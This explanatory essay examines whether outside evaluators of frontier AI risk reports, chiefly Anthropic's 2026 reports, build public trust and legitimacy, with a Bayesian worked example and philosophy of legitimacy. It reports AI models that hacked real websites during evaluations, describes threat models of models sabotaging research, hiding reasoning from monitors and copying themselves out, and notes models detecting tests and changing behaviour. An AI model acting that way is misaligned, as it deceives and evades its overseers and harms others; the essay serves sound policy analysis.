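# Public trust and legitimacy as reasons for outside scrutiny of AI risk assessments

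## What is an AI risk assessment, and who outside the company checks it?

An AI risk assessment is a developer's reasoned judgement of how likely its models are to cause severe harm and whether its safeguards are adequate. The companies that build the most capable systems assess their own models, and some now publish their assessments. Some also let outsiders test the models or read the reasoning, usually on terms the company has negotiated. One argument for outside scrutiny is that it gives the public reason to believe a developer and makes the developer's decisions more legitimate. Critics answer that outsiders who depend on a developer can give it a reputation for safety it has not earned.

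These companies are frontier developers, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) defines a "frontier" model or system as a general-purpose one whose performance is at most a year behind the best in existence.

A frontier developer normally works from a safety framework, a written policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do at each level of risk. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. By Anthropic's account, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. The original idea was that if a model reached a stated capability, the company would take a stated precaution. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research enough to fit two years of progress at the 2018–2024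 pace into one year.

The company writes these thresholds itself and can change them. Anthropic's (2026) online change log shows a complete rewrite in February 2026 and three smaller revisions by the end of May, one of which changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, contains recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap of safety goals, rules on internal governance and commitments related to competitors. A long chapter on risk reports sets rules for their timing, contents, external review and redaction (removing confidential material before publication).

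A risk report is the document in which a developer publishes its risk assessment. It covers all the models the company has in use at a given date, whereas a system card accompanies the release of a particular model. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was a trial of the format in October 2025. Anthropic published the first full version, *Risk Report* (2026), the following February and has committed to publishing a new one every three to six months.

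### How a rating comes about

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026. It runs to 186 pages and describes the position on 15 July. Anthropic organises it around three threat models, a threat model being a worked-out account of how AI could come to cause a catastrophe:

- Misalignment in high-stakes settings. A model with access to an organisation's systems deliberately does damage there, for example by sabotaging safety research, planting hidden weaknesses in code or copying itself to outside computers. Honest mistakes and sloppy code do not count.
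- Automated research and development. Models take over so much research work that catastrophic consequences follow.
- Chemical and biological weapons. Models help people to produce them.

Some accounts, including rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), count four threat models because they treat novel and non-novel weapons separately. Cyberattacks are not on the list, a choice the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found odd in *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi).

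For each threat model, Anthropic describes what its models can do, how they tend to behave and which safeguards are in place, and then gives a rating in words. The assessment starts from test results, but these rarely determine the rating, because someone still has to judge what a score means for the chance of a catastrophe. For example, Mowshowitz cites a test of how far a model could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers. Mythos 5, then the company's strongest released model, scored 50.3 per cent, and "Model 2", which Anthropic keeps for internal use, scored 62.8 per cent.

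Other tests are saturated, meaning that models score too close to the maximum for the results to distinguish between them. Most tests of autonomous work were saturated by February. Anthropic's rating of "very low" for automated research therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff members, according to the *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. Also in February, Anthropic wrote that ruling out that its then newest model had reached the research threshold required more subjective assessments than it would like.

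The argument on misalignment is the most explicit of the three, and it shows where the judgement enters. Anthropic wants to estimate the total expected catastrophic harm from misaligned computations, after safeguards have done their work. A computation is misaligned, in its definition, if a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles that Anthropic has written for the model, and if it could plausibly influence what the model puts out. Anthropic then sorts misalignment into three groups: the kinds it already knows about, severe unknown kinds that would appear across a broad range of situations ("pervasive"), and severe unknown kinds that appear only under narrow conditions ("context-dependent"). For each group,

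*risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent*

and the three results add up to the total. As Mowshowitz points out, this much is accounting and true by definition. The substance lies in what Anthropic claims about the factors: that known misalignment does little expected harm of the catastrophic sort, that pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to exist undiscovered, that context-dependent misalignment also carries little expected harm (a claim it makes with less confidence), and that its safeguards would probably contain most of what did occur.

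Nearly all of this depends on the claim that the models are bad at concealment. If a model could hide its reasoning and actions from Anthropic's monitoring, the absence of observed misconduct would prove little, and Anthropic concedes that many of its other claims would fail.

The full chain of arguments leads to "very low", the rating from February. Anthropic nonetheless raised the rating to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes the company as saying that its arguments "likely still support" the old rating, but its confidence in them had fallen. An episode Mowshowitz mentions helps explain why. During evaluations, Anthropic's models had unintended access to the open internet on 141,006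 occasions and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only through a retrospective search prompted by events at OpenAI. The late discovery gives the company reason to be less sure of any argument that it would have noticed a problem.

The wording had been shifting for months. Bowman and colleagues put the risk at very low but "not fully negligible" in October 2025. In April 2026 Anthropic rated a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, "very low, but higher than for previous models". In late June Anthropic (2026) corrected "low" to the intended "very low" in the executive summary of the Mythos 5 system card, but seven weeks later the official rating was "low".

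The other August ratings changed less clearly. Automated research was rated "low". rud.is reports no change since February, but METR's review lists the earlier rating as "very low". The rating for non-novel weapons rose, but no higher than "low", after Anthropic disclosed that for eleven months it had run about 133 million conversations between contractors and its models without the filters meant to block help with biological weapons.

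Two careful readers could accept every test score in these documents and still disagree about whether the risk is "very low", "low" or higher. They would be disagreeing about what the scores show about the threat, how much to rely on the safeguards, and how far to trust the company's description of both.

### Four kinds of outside check

An outsider can examine several different things, and public discussion tends to run them together under "third-party testing".

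The most familiar kind of outside check is testing the model. An evaluator, who may be a person or an organization outside the developer, gets access to the model and gives it tasks, such as finding flaws in software or answering questions that a weapon-maker might ask. The results are evidence about how that model, in that configuration, performs on those tasks. They don't show whether the developer has drawn any conclusion from the evidence, or whether that conclusion is right.

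In an external review, the reviewer reads the evidence and reasoning in the developer's risk report and gives a written judgement on whether they are sound. The reviewer may not run any tests. METR (2026) reviewed the automated-research section of Anthropic's February report in this way, with access to some non-public material. Since April, Anthropic's framework has allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees choose part of the company's board, to request such a review and approve the reviewers. Mowshowitz notes that the Trust had not requested one for the August report.

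Checking compliance with a safety framework means finding out whether the developer did what it promised. When Anthropic examined its own record in October 2024, it found that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late. Some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and in one domain the tests did not establish the safety margin that the policy required. Anthropic judged the risk from these lapses to be minimal. An outside checker would look for the same kinds of lapses in the company's records, but could judge independently how much they mattered. This kind of check is limited because a developer can comply fully with a framework that demands little.

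An audit, the most extensive form of scrutiny, is generally a check of a developer's claims and practices against a stated standard by an independent body with access to non-public information. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as "rigorous third-party verification of frontier AI developers' safety and ...", together with an evaluation of the developers' systems and practices against relevant standards, both based on "deep, secure access to non-public information". They want auditors to cover deliberate misuse, unintended AI behaviour, theft of models or data, and wider social effects such as addiction to AI.

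They argue that audits should cover the whole organisation because risk comes from the way software, computing hardware and company decision-making interact. A model can do harm without ever reaching a customer, and someone who tested only Anthropic's public products would miss its Model 2. Audits of this depth hardly exist yet. Brundage and colleagues set out four levels of assurance and place the best current practice at the lowest. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) comes closer than most work to examining the whole organisation, since it assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but it was a pilot and covered only one type of risk.

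The missing weapons filters show how much the choice of check can matter. An evaluator who tested Claude through the public product would have had no reason to suspect a gap in the contractors' version. Anthropic had not noticed the gap, so a reviewer who relied on its description of the safeguards would have missed it too. An outsider with access to the contractors' systems or their logs would have had a fair chance of finding it, if the terms of the work covered those systems.

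### Who does the checking

Governments have set up technical institutes for this purpose, chiefly the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They mainly test models, in some cases before release and by agreement with the developers.

METR is the most prominent of the non-profits, and it both tests models and reviews risk reports. Commercial firms are interested too. *Frontier AI Auditing* has contributors from the AI Underwriting Company and from UL Solutions, which is best known for certifying the safety of electrical products. Its other contributors include people from METR, the non-profits Transluce and SaferAI, and universities such as Oxford, Cambridge and Stanford. Brundage and colleagues would like for-profit and non-profit auditors to develop together, partly so that governments don't have to supply all the expertise.

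Developers also invite individual experts. Some join a red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses. Others bring knowledge the company may lack, in a field such as biology. Many outsiders check the company's work without an invitation. Mowshowitz used the published document and had no special access, and academics often study models through the same interface that any customer can pay to use.

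Most third-party assessment today relies on public information and public products, according to Brundage and colleagues. When a developer gives assessors more access, it generally does so under a one-off contract whose terms the public seldom sees. The developer can also have a large say in when the work happens, what it covers and whether the results are published.

### Why let outsiders in?

People who favour outside scrutiny have at least five reasons for it, and the reasons do not all call for the same arrangement.

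The simplest reason for outside scrutiny is that outsiders find errors. One set of filters was off for eleven months, and an outside reviewer might have caught this sooner. Scrutiny may also deter carelessness, since staff who expect an inspection have reason to keep better records and test more thoroughly, even if the inspector finds nothing.

Regulators and lawmakers need evidence that does not come solely from the company they are supposed to oversee. Anthropic said its production safeguards would have prevented the behaviour seen in three incidents. In a 2026 letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, called this "an assertion no one outside Anthropic can evaluate" as long as the company withholds the logs.

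An inspection could serve all three of these purposes even if its findings were confidential and went only to the company's board or a government office.

The remaining two reasons, public trust and legitimacy, are the subject of what follows. They differ from the others because they concern people who will never see the evidence. Ordinary citizens cannot inspect a frontier model, but an outside check might give them a reason to believe what the developer tells them. Trust is distinct from trustworthiness, which means actually being reliable and honest, and a company can have either without the other. Legitimacy matters because a developer that judges the risk to be "low" and goes ahead accepts that risk on behalf of many people who had no part in the decision. Its decision is legitimate in the normative sense if it has rightful authority to do this, and in the sociological sense if people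 accept its authority as rightful.

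## Why would an outside check give the public reason to believe a developer?

An outside check gives the public reason to believe a developer when the evaluator could have found a problem and would have reported it. A developer's own assurance is weaker evidence, because the company would like to give it whatever the facts are. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. The developer knows far more about its models than the public does.
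2. The developer gains when people believe that the risk is low, whether or not it is.
3. People would therefore hear much the same assurance from a safe developer as from an unsafe one, and hearing it should change their minds only a little.
4. An evaluator who has seen the evidence, has no stake in the answer and can publish a bad one would tend to give the two developers different verdicts.
5. People who know this should become more confident after a good verdict and less confident after a bad one.

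Even an honest developer can reach a wrong conclusion about risk, and an outside reader of its risk report would find it hard to notice the error. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work, or to approve a model early so that it meets its launch date. They also cite research on groupthink, the tendency of close-knit teams to explain away warnings and keep their doubts to themselves.

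In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues compared AI developers with tobacco companies. Cigarette makers knew a great deal about their product, but few people today would rely on their word alone about smoking and health. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) counts their paper in a growing literature which holds that evidence about AI models is credible only if outsiders can scrutinise the models independently of developers. The comparison is unfair to AI companies in one respect, since Anthropic itself disclosed the gap in its weapons filters and raised its own risk rating. Bad news from a company about itself is fairly strong evidence, because the company has little reason to invent it, but good news is harder to trust.

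Developers could narrow the gap in knowledge by publishing more, but only partly. Some details would help attackers or expose users' data, and Brundage and colleagues accept that many should stay confidential. Much of the rest means little to a reader without training. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) also points out that a firm that documents its system's weaknesses gives regulators, plaintiffs and competitors a guide to them, while a rival that says little avoids this disadvantage. These disclosures also earn only limited trust because nobody has verified them. An evaluator with confidential access can partly solve the problem by giving the public a verdict on material it cannot see for itself.

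### Trust where it is deserved

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in her 2013 talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?* that the proper aim is to trust the trustworthy and refuse trust to everyone else. She rejected the goal of increasing trust in institutions of any kind: "More trust is not an intelligent aim in this life." The clients of the fraudster Bernard Madoff trusted him and lost their savings. On her view, outside checks should not aim simply to make the public trust AI companies more.

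O'Neill had applied the point to auditing four years earlier in *What makes a Good Auditor?*, arguing that audits bear on trust only because a well-conducted audit shows who is trustworthy and who is not. An audit that leads people to trust the untrustworthy is not worth having. Mistrusting the trustworthy also does harm, and her example is the parents who refused the MMR vaccine and exposed their children to measles. By this standard, outside testing of AI models succeeds when confidence rises after a good finding and when it falls after a bad one. A poll that shows rising trust in AI companies does not show whether they deserve it.

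O'Neill distinguishes between using accountability to give institutions a reason to behave well and using it to give non-experts some evidence for deciding whom to trust. A system can do the first and fail at the second. Her example is the medical consent form, which may protect a hospital from liability although the patient who signs it understands very little of it. Simplified information can also mislead. School league tables are easy to read, but they treat a pass in one subject as equal to a pass in any other, which the evidence does not support.

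Both mistakes are easy to make with AI risk assessments. Few members of the public will read 186 pages from Anthropic, and the single word "low" leaves out most of what an expert would want to dispute. An outside verdict that nobody can follow, or that is reduced to a badge, might improve the company's conduct without helping the public judge it. O'Neill also observed that reported trust in British institutions had mostly declined over the decades in which scrutiny of them grew. She doesn't claim to have shown that scrutiny caused the decline, and she has doubts about the polls, but the pattern is a reason not to assume that more checking will automatically produce trust.

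### Claims that someone can check

An evaluator can help only if the developer says something definite. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), a report with 59 authors, several of them at OpenAI and Google, builds a programme for AI around this requirement. Its central term is the "verifiable claim", a falsifiable statement whose likelihood people can assess with evidence and arguments. The report compares AI with air travel. Passengers board a plane because of the technology, laws, norms and institutions that keep flying safe, and the manufacturer's publicity about safety has little influence on their decision.

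Some of the claims developers make are much easier to verify than others. An auditor with access to a company's records can check whether it follows its own written rules on the use of data, but there is no agreed test for whether it acts in society's interests. A risk rating of "low" falls somewhere between the two. Brundage and colleagues recommended a method from the nuclear, aviation and defence industries that breaks such a judgement into parts. The company states a main claim and the smaller claims that support it, gives evidence for each, and explains how the evidence supports the claim. An evaluator can then challenge each part separately. For Anthropic's August report, an outsider could test how well the models hide their reasoning or whether monitoring covers all the systems it should. Rating the risk "low" would still require judgement, but a second person would have made that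 judgement after seeing the evidence.

The 2020 report calls for "well-calibrated" trust, meaning that people's confidence in a claim is proportional to the evidence for it. The report predicts that when nobody can verify claims, people will drift towards blind trust or blind rejection, so some will use AI where it is dangerous and others will avoid it where it would help. This is close to O'Neill's view, except that the report treats trust as a matter of degree.

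Even a good check of a developer's claims leaves out part of what people mean by trust. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021) notes that trust in a technology depends mainly on its competence and reliability, whereas trust in people and institutions also depends on their motives and integrity. The paper acknowledges that its proposals, including auditing, mostly leave motives aside. An evaluator may establish that a safeguard worked in July, but that is much weaker evidence about what the company will do when a competitor overtakes it in December.

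The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) reached a similar view through a public consultation. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), a chapter of its report on AI accountability, acknowledges that companies have the best access to their own systems and that their internal evaluations were more mature in 2024 than anything outsiders offered. It warns that pressure to open internal assessments to outsiders could make them less rigorous. The agency still thought self-assessment was unlikely to be enough, because a company may judge itself more leniently than an outsider would, and it called independence "crucial to sustain public trust" in the results. It also wanted auditors to disclose the scope and method of their work. Without knowing what an evaluator examined, readers can't tell how much a favourable verdict covers.

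*Frontier AI Auditing* sets the most demanding target. Brundage and colleagues want audits to give "justified confidence" to outsiders, including people who strongly distrust frontier AI companies. "Justified" rules out reassurance that goes beyond the evidence. Including sceptics matters just as much, because someone who already believes a developer will accept a light check, while a sceptic will ask whether the company chose what the auditor saw or deceived the auditor outright. The paper's four levels of assurance therefore reflect how much an auditor takes on trust from the company. Brundage and colleagues say the two highest levels are not yet feasible, so a determined sceptic still has grounds for doubt.

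### What developers say they want from it

Developers use the trust argument themselves. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to validate safety claims, guard against blind spots and "foster trust" in the company's evaluations and safeguards. One of its examples shows how an outside check can give readers useful evidence. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and alter, OpenAI tested how dangerous a malicious user could make it through further training. Few outsiders had the equipment to repeat the experiment, so OpenAI asked outsiders to review its method and results instead. It changed the final procedure in response to their comments, and recorded which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others.

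According to the same post, OpenAI's assessors sign confidentiality agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish, which it says is to protect confidential information and ensure factual accuracy. It offers to pay all of them, though some decline, and it states that no payment depends on the result. The payment rule supports the trust argument, because an evaluator who would earn less for bad news has a reason to withhold it. The approval rule weakens that argument, because even if OpenAI uses its power exactly as it describes, the public sees only the reports it approved and cannot know whether it held back others or softened any.

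The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, is more guarded. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) says that outside assessments "may help to confirm or build confidence in safety claims", but only "in appropriate contexts". It adds that they complement internal work rather than replace it, and that there are other ways to build confidence. The Forum has some grounds for caution, because few organisations can do this work rigorously and securely, and their results are hard to compare without technical standards.

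The Forum also distinguishes outsiders who check a developer's claims from those who supply expertise and extra help. Both can make a model safer, but expertise and extra help give the public little reason to believe the developer. A biologist who helps a company design a test improves the test, but the company still judges the results. When a developer says it "worked with external experts", the public needs to know whether the experts checked its claims or helped with its tests.

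### A worked example

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, shows how much the differences between checks can matter. The figures here are hypothetical.

Suppose that a developer claims its safeguards are adequate, and that a member of the public thinks this 70 per cent likely to be true. Someone then checks the claim and announces that it has passed. The new degree of belief is

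*(p × t) ÷ (p × t + (1 − p) × f)*

where *p* is the starting belief, *t* is the chance that the check passes a true claim, and *f* is the chance that it passes a false one.

Suppose that 700 of 1,000 claims of this sort are true, so a reader starts out 70 per cent confident in any one of them. A self-assessment passes 95 per cent of the true claims and 80 per cent of the false ones, or 665 true claims and 240 false ones. Of the 905 that pass, 73.5 per cent are true, so a pass raises the reader's confidence by three and a half points. An independent evaluator passes 90 per cent of the true claims and 20 per cent of the false ones, or 630 and 60, and its pass raises confidence to 91 per cent. A captured evaluator, one so dependent on the developer that it seldom reports bad news, passes 95 per cent of the true claims and 70 per cent of the false ones. Its pass raises confidence to 76 per cent,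 hardly more than the self-assessment does.

| Check | Passes a true claim | Passes a false claim | Belief after a pass (start: 70%) | Belief after a fail (start: 70%) | Belief after a pass (start: 30%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | 95% | 80% | 73.5% | 37% | 34% |
| Independent check | 90% | 20% | 91% | 23% | 66% |
| Captured check | 95% | 70% | 76% | 28% | 37% |

The independent evaluator wrongly fails 70 of the 700 true claims, more than the other two do. A pass from it is still much stronger evidence, because it passes so few false claims. The strength of that evidence depends on the ratio of *t* to *f*, which is 4.5 for the independent check, about 1.4 for the captured one and about 1.2 for the self-assessment. A developer that wants the public to believe it should therefore prefer an evaluator who sometimes rejects its claims.

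The last column shows a sceptic who starts out 30 per cent confident that the claim is true. That confidence would rise to 34 per cent on the company's word alone, 37 per cent with the captured check or 66 per cent with the independent check. Only the independent check would lead the sceptic to think the claim more likely true than false. This is a modest version of what Brundage and colleagues hope audits can do for people who distrust the industry. Surveys and experiments would be needed to show whether real people revise their beliefs this way.

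The figure of 20 per cent assumes that the evaluator is competent as well as honest. An evaluator with no ties to the developer has reason to report what it finds but may still miss a great deal. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, access to a model's answers alone is too little for many rigorous audits, and the developer decides who gets more. Papakonstantinou and colleagues add that the most capable models increasingly detect when someone is testing them and adjust their behaviour. If such obstacles led an honest evaluator to pass 60 per cent of false claims, a pass would raise belief from 70 per cent to only 78 per cent, about as far as the captured check does.

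### Who would check the evaluators?

A sceptical reader might reply that an outside check only moves the problem from the developer to the evaluator. The public relies on an evaluator because it cannot judge a frontier model, but it cannot judge the evaluator's work either. If it needs someone to vouch for the evaluator, it will need someone to vouch for that person too, and so on without end.

Supporters of auditing don't dispute this. Avin and colleagues write that auditing can add to trust only if people trust the auditors and failing an audit has serious consequences. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, drawn from her BBC Reith Lectures, O'Neill (2002) says the old question "who will guard the guardians?" has no complete answer, because every guarantee ultimately rests on some trust. She takes this as a reason to place trust carefully, which she thinks people can do when they can trace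 a statement to a particular source and run some checks on it.

This reply works because the questions get easier to answer further along the chain. Hardly anyone can tell whether a model could help build a biological weapon, but many more people, including journalists and members of parliament, can find out who paid an evaluator, who selected it, whether it has ever embarrassed a developer, and what it stands to lose if it is wrong. O'Neill gives the example of a shopper who knows little about computers but can judge a brand and a guarantee. The 2020 report by Brundage and colleagues cites accountancy, where firms prefer to hire auditors with a reputation for credibility, and proposes that governments and civil society hold AI auditors to account. Brundage and colleagues also considered licensing, but were unsure that it would suit such a varied field.

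The worked example above can be extended to a reader who doesn't know whether an evaluator is independent or captured and gives each an even chance. With the same figures, a pass from this evaluator still raises the reader's belief in the developer's claim from 70 to about 83 per cent. The public can therefore learn something from a verdict before settling whom to trust. The reader also learns about the evaluator. Since captured evaluators pass more claims, a pass raises the chance that this one is captured from 50 to 56 per cent, while a fail raises the chance that it is independent from 50 to 71 per cent. An evaluator that has published substantive findings a developer disliked is therefore somewhat more believable when it later reports good news.

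How well outside checks work in practice depends on how much people can find out about the evaluators. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* reports that auditors still lack shared standards, tools and protections, and that researchers who probe models risk losing their access or facing legal threats. An evaluator facing those risks has a motive to soften its findings, and outsiders can't easily tell a softened report from a clean result. Even simple questions about an evaluator are hard to answer when the public can't see its contracts. An outside check can still give the public reason to trust a developer, but facts about the evaluator have to be public along with its verdict.

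### Confidence as a selling point

Another objection is that much of the case for auditing is commercial. *Frontier AI Auditing* says audits will help developers win over hesitant corporate customers and government agencies, set their products apart when they bid for contracts, and supply evidence they can use in court. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) mentions help with procurement decisions in the same sentence as public trust. Some of the contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* also work for organisations that carry out assessments or could sell them. A critic may suspect that "public trust" really means market confidence, and O'Neill's lecture on auditors notes that misplaced trust is valuable to people who want to dupe others.

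Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that outside checks work because they reward careful developers commercially. They draw on the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons". When buyers cannot tell a sound used car from a bad one, they offer a low price for both, so the owner of the sound car gets nothing for its quality. Similarly, a developer that spends heavily on safety cannot charge for it while a careless rival makes identical claims. Even investors who care about the difference struggle to see it. The paper cites a 2026 survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners in which 73 per cent agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14 per cent rated their own ability to assess AI risks as good. A credible outside check would let buyers and investors see which firms are careful, and those firms could then profit from their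 care.

This answer is good only if the check can tell careful firms from careless ones. In the worked example, a firm with inadequate safeguards has a one-in-five chance of passing the independent evaluator's check and a seven-in-ten chance of passing the captured evaluator's. If all evaluators were captured, careless firms would collect most of the reward too, and customers would pay extra for very little.

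A developer's customers have different interests from the public. A bank that buys an AI system wants to know that it will work and keep data safe. The bank has less reason to pay for a thorough inquiry into whether the developer's unreleased models could sabotage research or help someone make a weapon, since most of the harm would fall on other people. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that audits meant to support private decisions place different demands on the auditor than audits meant to make commitments credible where trust is scarce. An audit that satisfies every customer can therefore leave out the risks that matter most to everyone else.

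A doubtful customer can buy from someone else. But as O'Neill observed in her Reith Lectures, nobody can opt out of a public harm, so people's tolerance of one is poor evidence that they trust whoever causes it. A reliable verdict on a developer has practical value for the public mainly if people hear about a bad one and they or their representatives can act on it.

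## What would make a developer's decision about risk legitimate?

A developer's decision to accept a risk is legitimate if the developer has the right to make that decision for everyone who would bear the risk. An accurate estimate of the risk does not give the developer that right. Someone who lives beside a planned chemical plant might believe the owner's estimate of the chance of an explosion and still deny that the owner has the right to decide alone that the town should live with it. Further checks on the estimate would not answer this objection, because the neighbour already believes the estimate.

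### Estimating a risk and accepting it

Risk managers separate estimating a risk from deciding whether to accept it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) follows the international standards in calling the first step risk analysis, which means estimating how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. In the next step, risk evaluation, someone compares the result with criteria chosen beforehand and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it is not, the developer should add safeguards and assess the risk again.

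In older industries the criteria are often numerical. Under US aviation rules, the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is "broadly acceptable". Engineers can estimate how often a part will fail, but the one-in-a-billion limit is a judgment about how safe flying should be. Ziosi and colleagues point out that the Federal Aviation Administration sets this limit, not the airlines or manufacturers. Tech Policy Press' *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* makes the same point about food and medicines, where independent institutions decide how much risk is tolerable.

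Frontier developers mostly estimate the risk and decide how much is acceptable themselves. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the capability thresholds in developers' safety frameworks stand in for risk without stating how likely or severe a harm would have to be to be unacceptable. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* describes a more direct rule, for example that a model must not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a fixed number of percentage points. Such a rule makes the decision about acceptable risk explicit, so people can dispute it. A rating such as "low" obscures that decision because readers can take it as an estimate of the risk, a judgment that the risk is acceptable, or both.

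Developers could ask other people how much risk is acceptable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores companies on whether they consult the public or seek regulators' guidance on this question. One developer scored zero because the assessment found no evidence of either. It also scored zero on whether it explains why its tolerance for risk might differ from the norms of other industries.

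### Accepted authority and rightful authority

In the sociological sense, a developer is legitimate if people generally regard what it does as proper by the norms and beliefs of their society. Suchman (1995), in *Managing Legitimacy*, distinguishes three kinds of legitimacy. Pragmatic legitimacy rests on people's own interests, such as those of a customer whose business depends on the model. Moral legitimacy rests on approval of the developer's conduct, perhaps because people think a responsible company allows outside scrutiny. Cognitive legitimacy comes from familiarity, when an arrangement makes sense to people and they take it for granted. If outside testing became routine, the public might accept a release that followed a test simply because releases always happen that way.

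None of this shows that the developer was entitled to decide. That is a question for political philosophy, which treats legitimacy as a standard that power has to meet, whatever people believe about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) describes several rival accounts. For John Locke and his followers, legitimate power needs the consent of the governed. For John Rawls, it must follow a constitution whose essentials all citizens, as reasonable people, could endorse. Others, following Jean-Jacques Rousseau, hold that the people concerned must be able to take part in the decision.

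A frontier developer has difficulty with all three. Its customers have agreed to its terms of service, but that is hardly consent to the risk of a catastrophe, and most of the people at risk have agreed to nothing. The developer can give reasons for going ahead, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires it to record them, but they may not be reasons that everyone could accept. Someone who wants neither company to proceed will not accept the argument that a less careful rival would otherwise get there first. People outside the company usually learn of the decision after the company has made it, too late to take part.

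The philosopher John Simmons argued that showing a state to be morally better than no state would justify having one, but would not give any particular state authority over any particular person. He thought a state had that authority only over people who had actually consented to it. By the same reasoning, an outside evaluator could show that releasing a model was better for the world than withholding it without settling who had the right to release it. Followers of Rawls can reply that Simmons separates justification from legitimacy too sharply, since legitimacy is largely about whether the use of power can be justified. Even on their view, though, the people affected must be able to accept the justification, and a correct risk estimate is only part of what that requires.

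A defender of the developers could object that these theories concern governments. The Encyclopedia of the Philosophy of Law and Social Philosophy's *Legitimacy* gives states, international agencies and municipalities as its examples, and an AI company doesn't issue commands to the public. Ordinary firms also expose strangers to danger without asking them, as a haulage company does when it sends lorries past schools. But the haulier follows speed limits and safety rules set by a public authority, and its right to use the road comes largely from those rules. A developer that keeps within a legal limit on catastrophic risk could claim legitimacy on the same grounds. Where no such limit exists, the developer is relying on its own judgement about other people's safety, and the stakes are much higher than with a lorry.

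### Who has a say, how the process runs, what results

Research on the European Union offers a practical way to sort out what evaluators can contribute. In *Is there a deficit of throughput legitimacy in the EU?*, Schmidt (2019) takes two sources of legitimacy from the political scientist Fritz Scharpf and adds a third. Input legitimacy comes from citizens' participation and from leaders' responsiveness to them. Output legitimacy comes from policies that work and serve the common good. Throughput legitimacy, her addition, comes from the quality of the process between input and output. Her earlier *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2012) sums up the three as government by the people, for the people and with the people.

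Outside evaluators can improve results. If a test exposes a weak safeguard and the developer repairs it, everyone is a little safer, including people who have never heard of the test. But good results are hard to demonstrate in advance when the danger is rare. If a developer's models carried a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe each year, the developer would still have a 77 per cent chance (0.95⁵) of getting through five years without one, so the public could learn little from a clean record. A developer therefore cannot base its claim to legitimacy on results in the way that a government can point to falling crime.

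Evaluators can contribute most to the process by which a developer reaches its decision. Schmidt judges a process by its efficacy, accountability, transparency, inclusiveness and openness to consultation. A reviewer makes the developer more accountable by asking it to defend its reasoning, and makes the process more transparent by publishing the answer. This would be especially useful for models that a company uses only internally, because Ziosi and colleagues report that outsiders know far less about how developers make decisions about these models than about public releases. The criteria can conflict. A developer may show an evaluator more if the evaluator promises to publish less, which helps the evaluator find faults but makes the developer's reasoning harder for the public to follow.

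A technical evaluation adds almost nothing to input legitimacy. An expert who measures how much a model helps a would-be weapon-maker does not ask the people affected whether they accept the risk, and the measurement gives them no more influence over the model's release.

Schmidt argues that good results can partly make up for weak participation, and strong participation for poor results, but that even an excellent process can't make up for either. A bad process, however, can damage the legitimacy gained from both. Her example is the European Commission under Jacques Santer, which resigned in 1999 over charges of nepotism and abusive contracting. The scandal obscured the Commission's real achievements and gave its opponents new arguments about the EU's lack of democracy. If Schmidt's account applies to AI companies, a poor review process reduces a developer's legitimacy, but even a very good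 one doesn't by itself give the developer the right to decide.

### An evaluator confirms a 1 per cent risk

Suppose that a developer estimates that releasing its new model carries a 1 per cent chance of severe harm over the following year. An independent evaluator with full access checks the evidence and arrives at the same figure. (Real risk reports seldom offer a number this definite, so the example flatters them.)

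When a competent outside reviewer finds no sign that the developer understated the risk to suit itself, opponents can no longer dismiss the developer's figure as publicity, and everyone can argue about the same number.

An annual risk of one in a hundred is a hundred times the level at which the British nuclear industry considers a risk of death unacceptable. The comparison is rough, because the two figures may describe very different harms and the benefits also differ, but somebody has to decide whether AI should meet a similar standard and, if not, why not.

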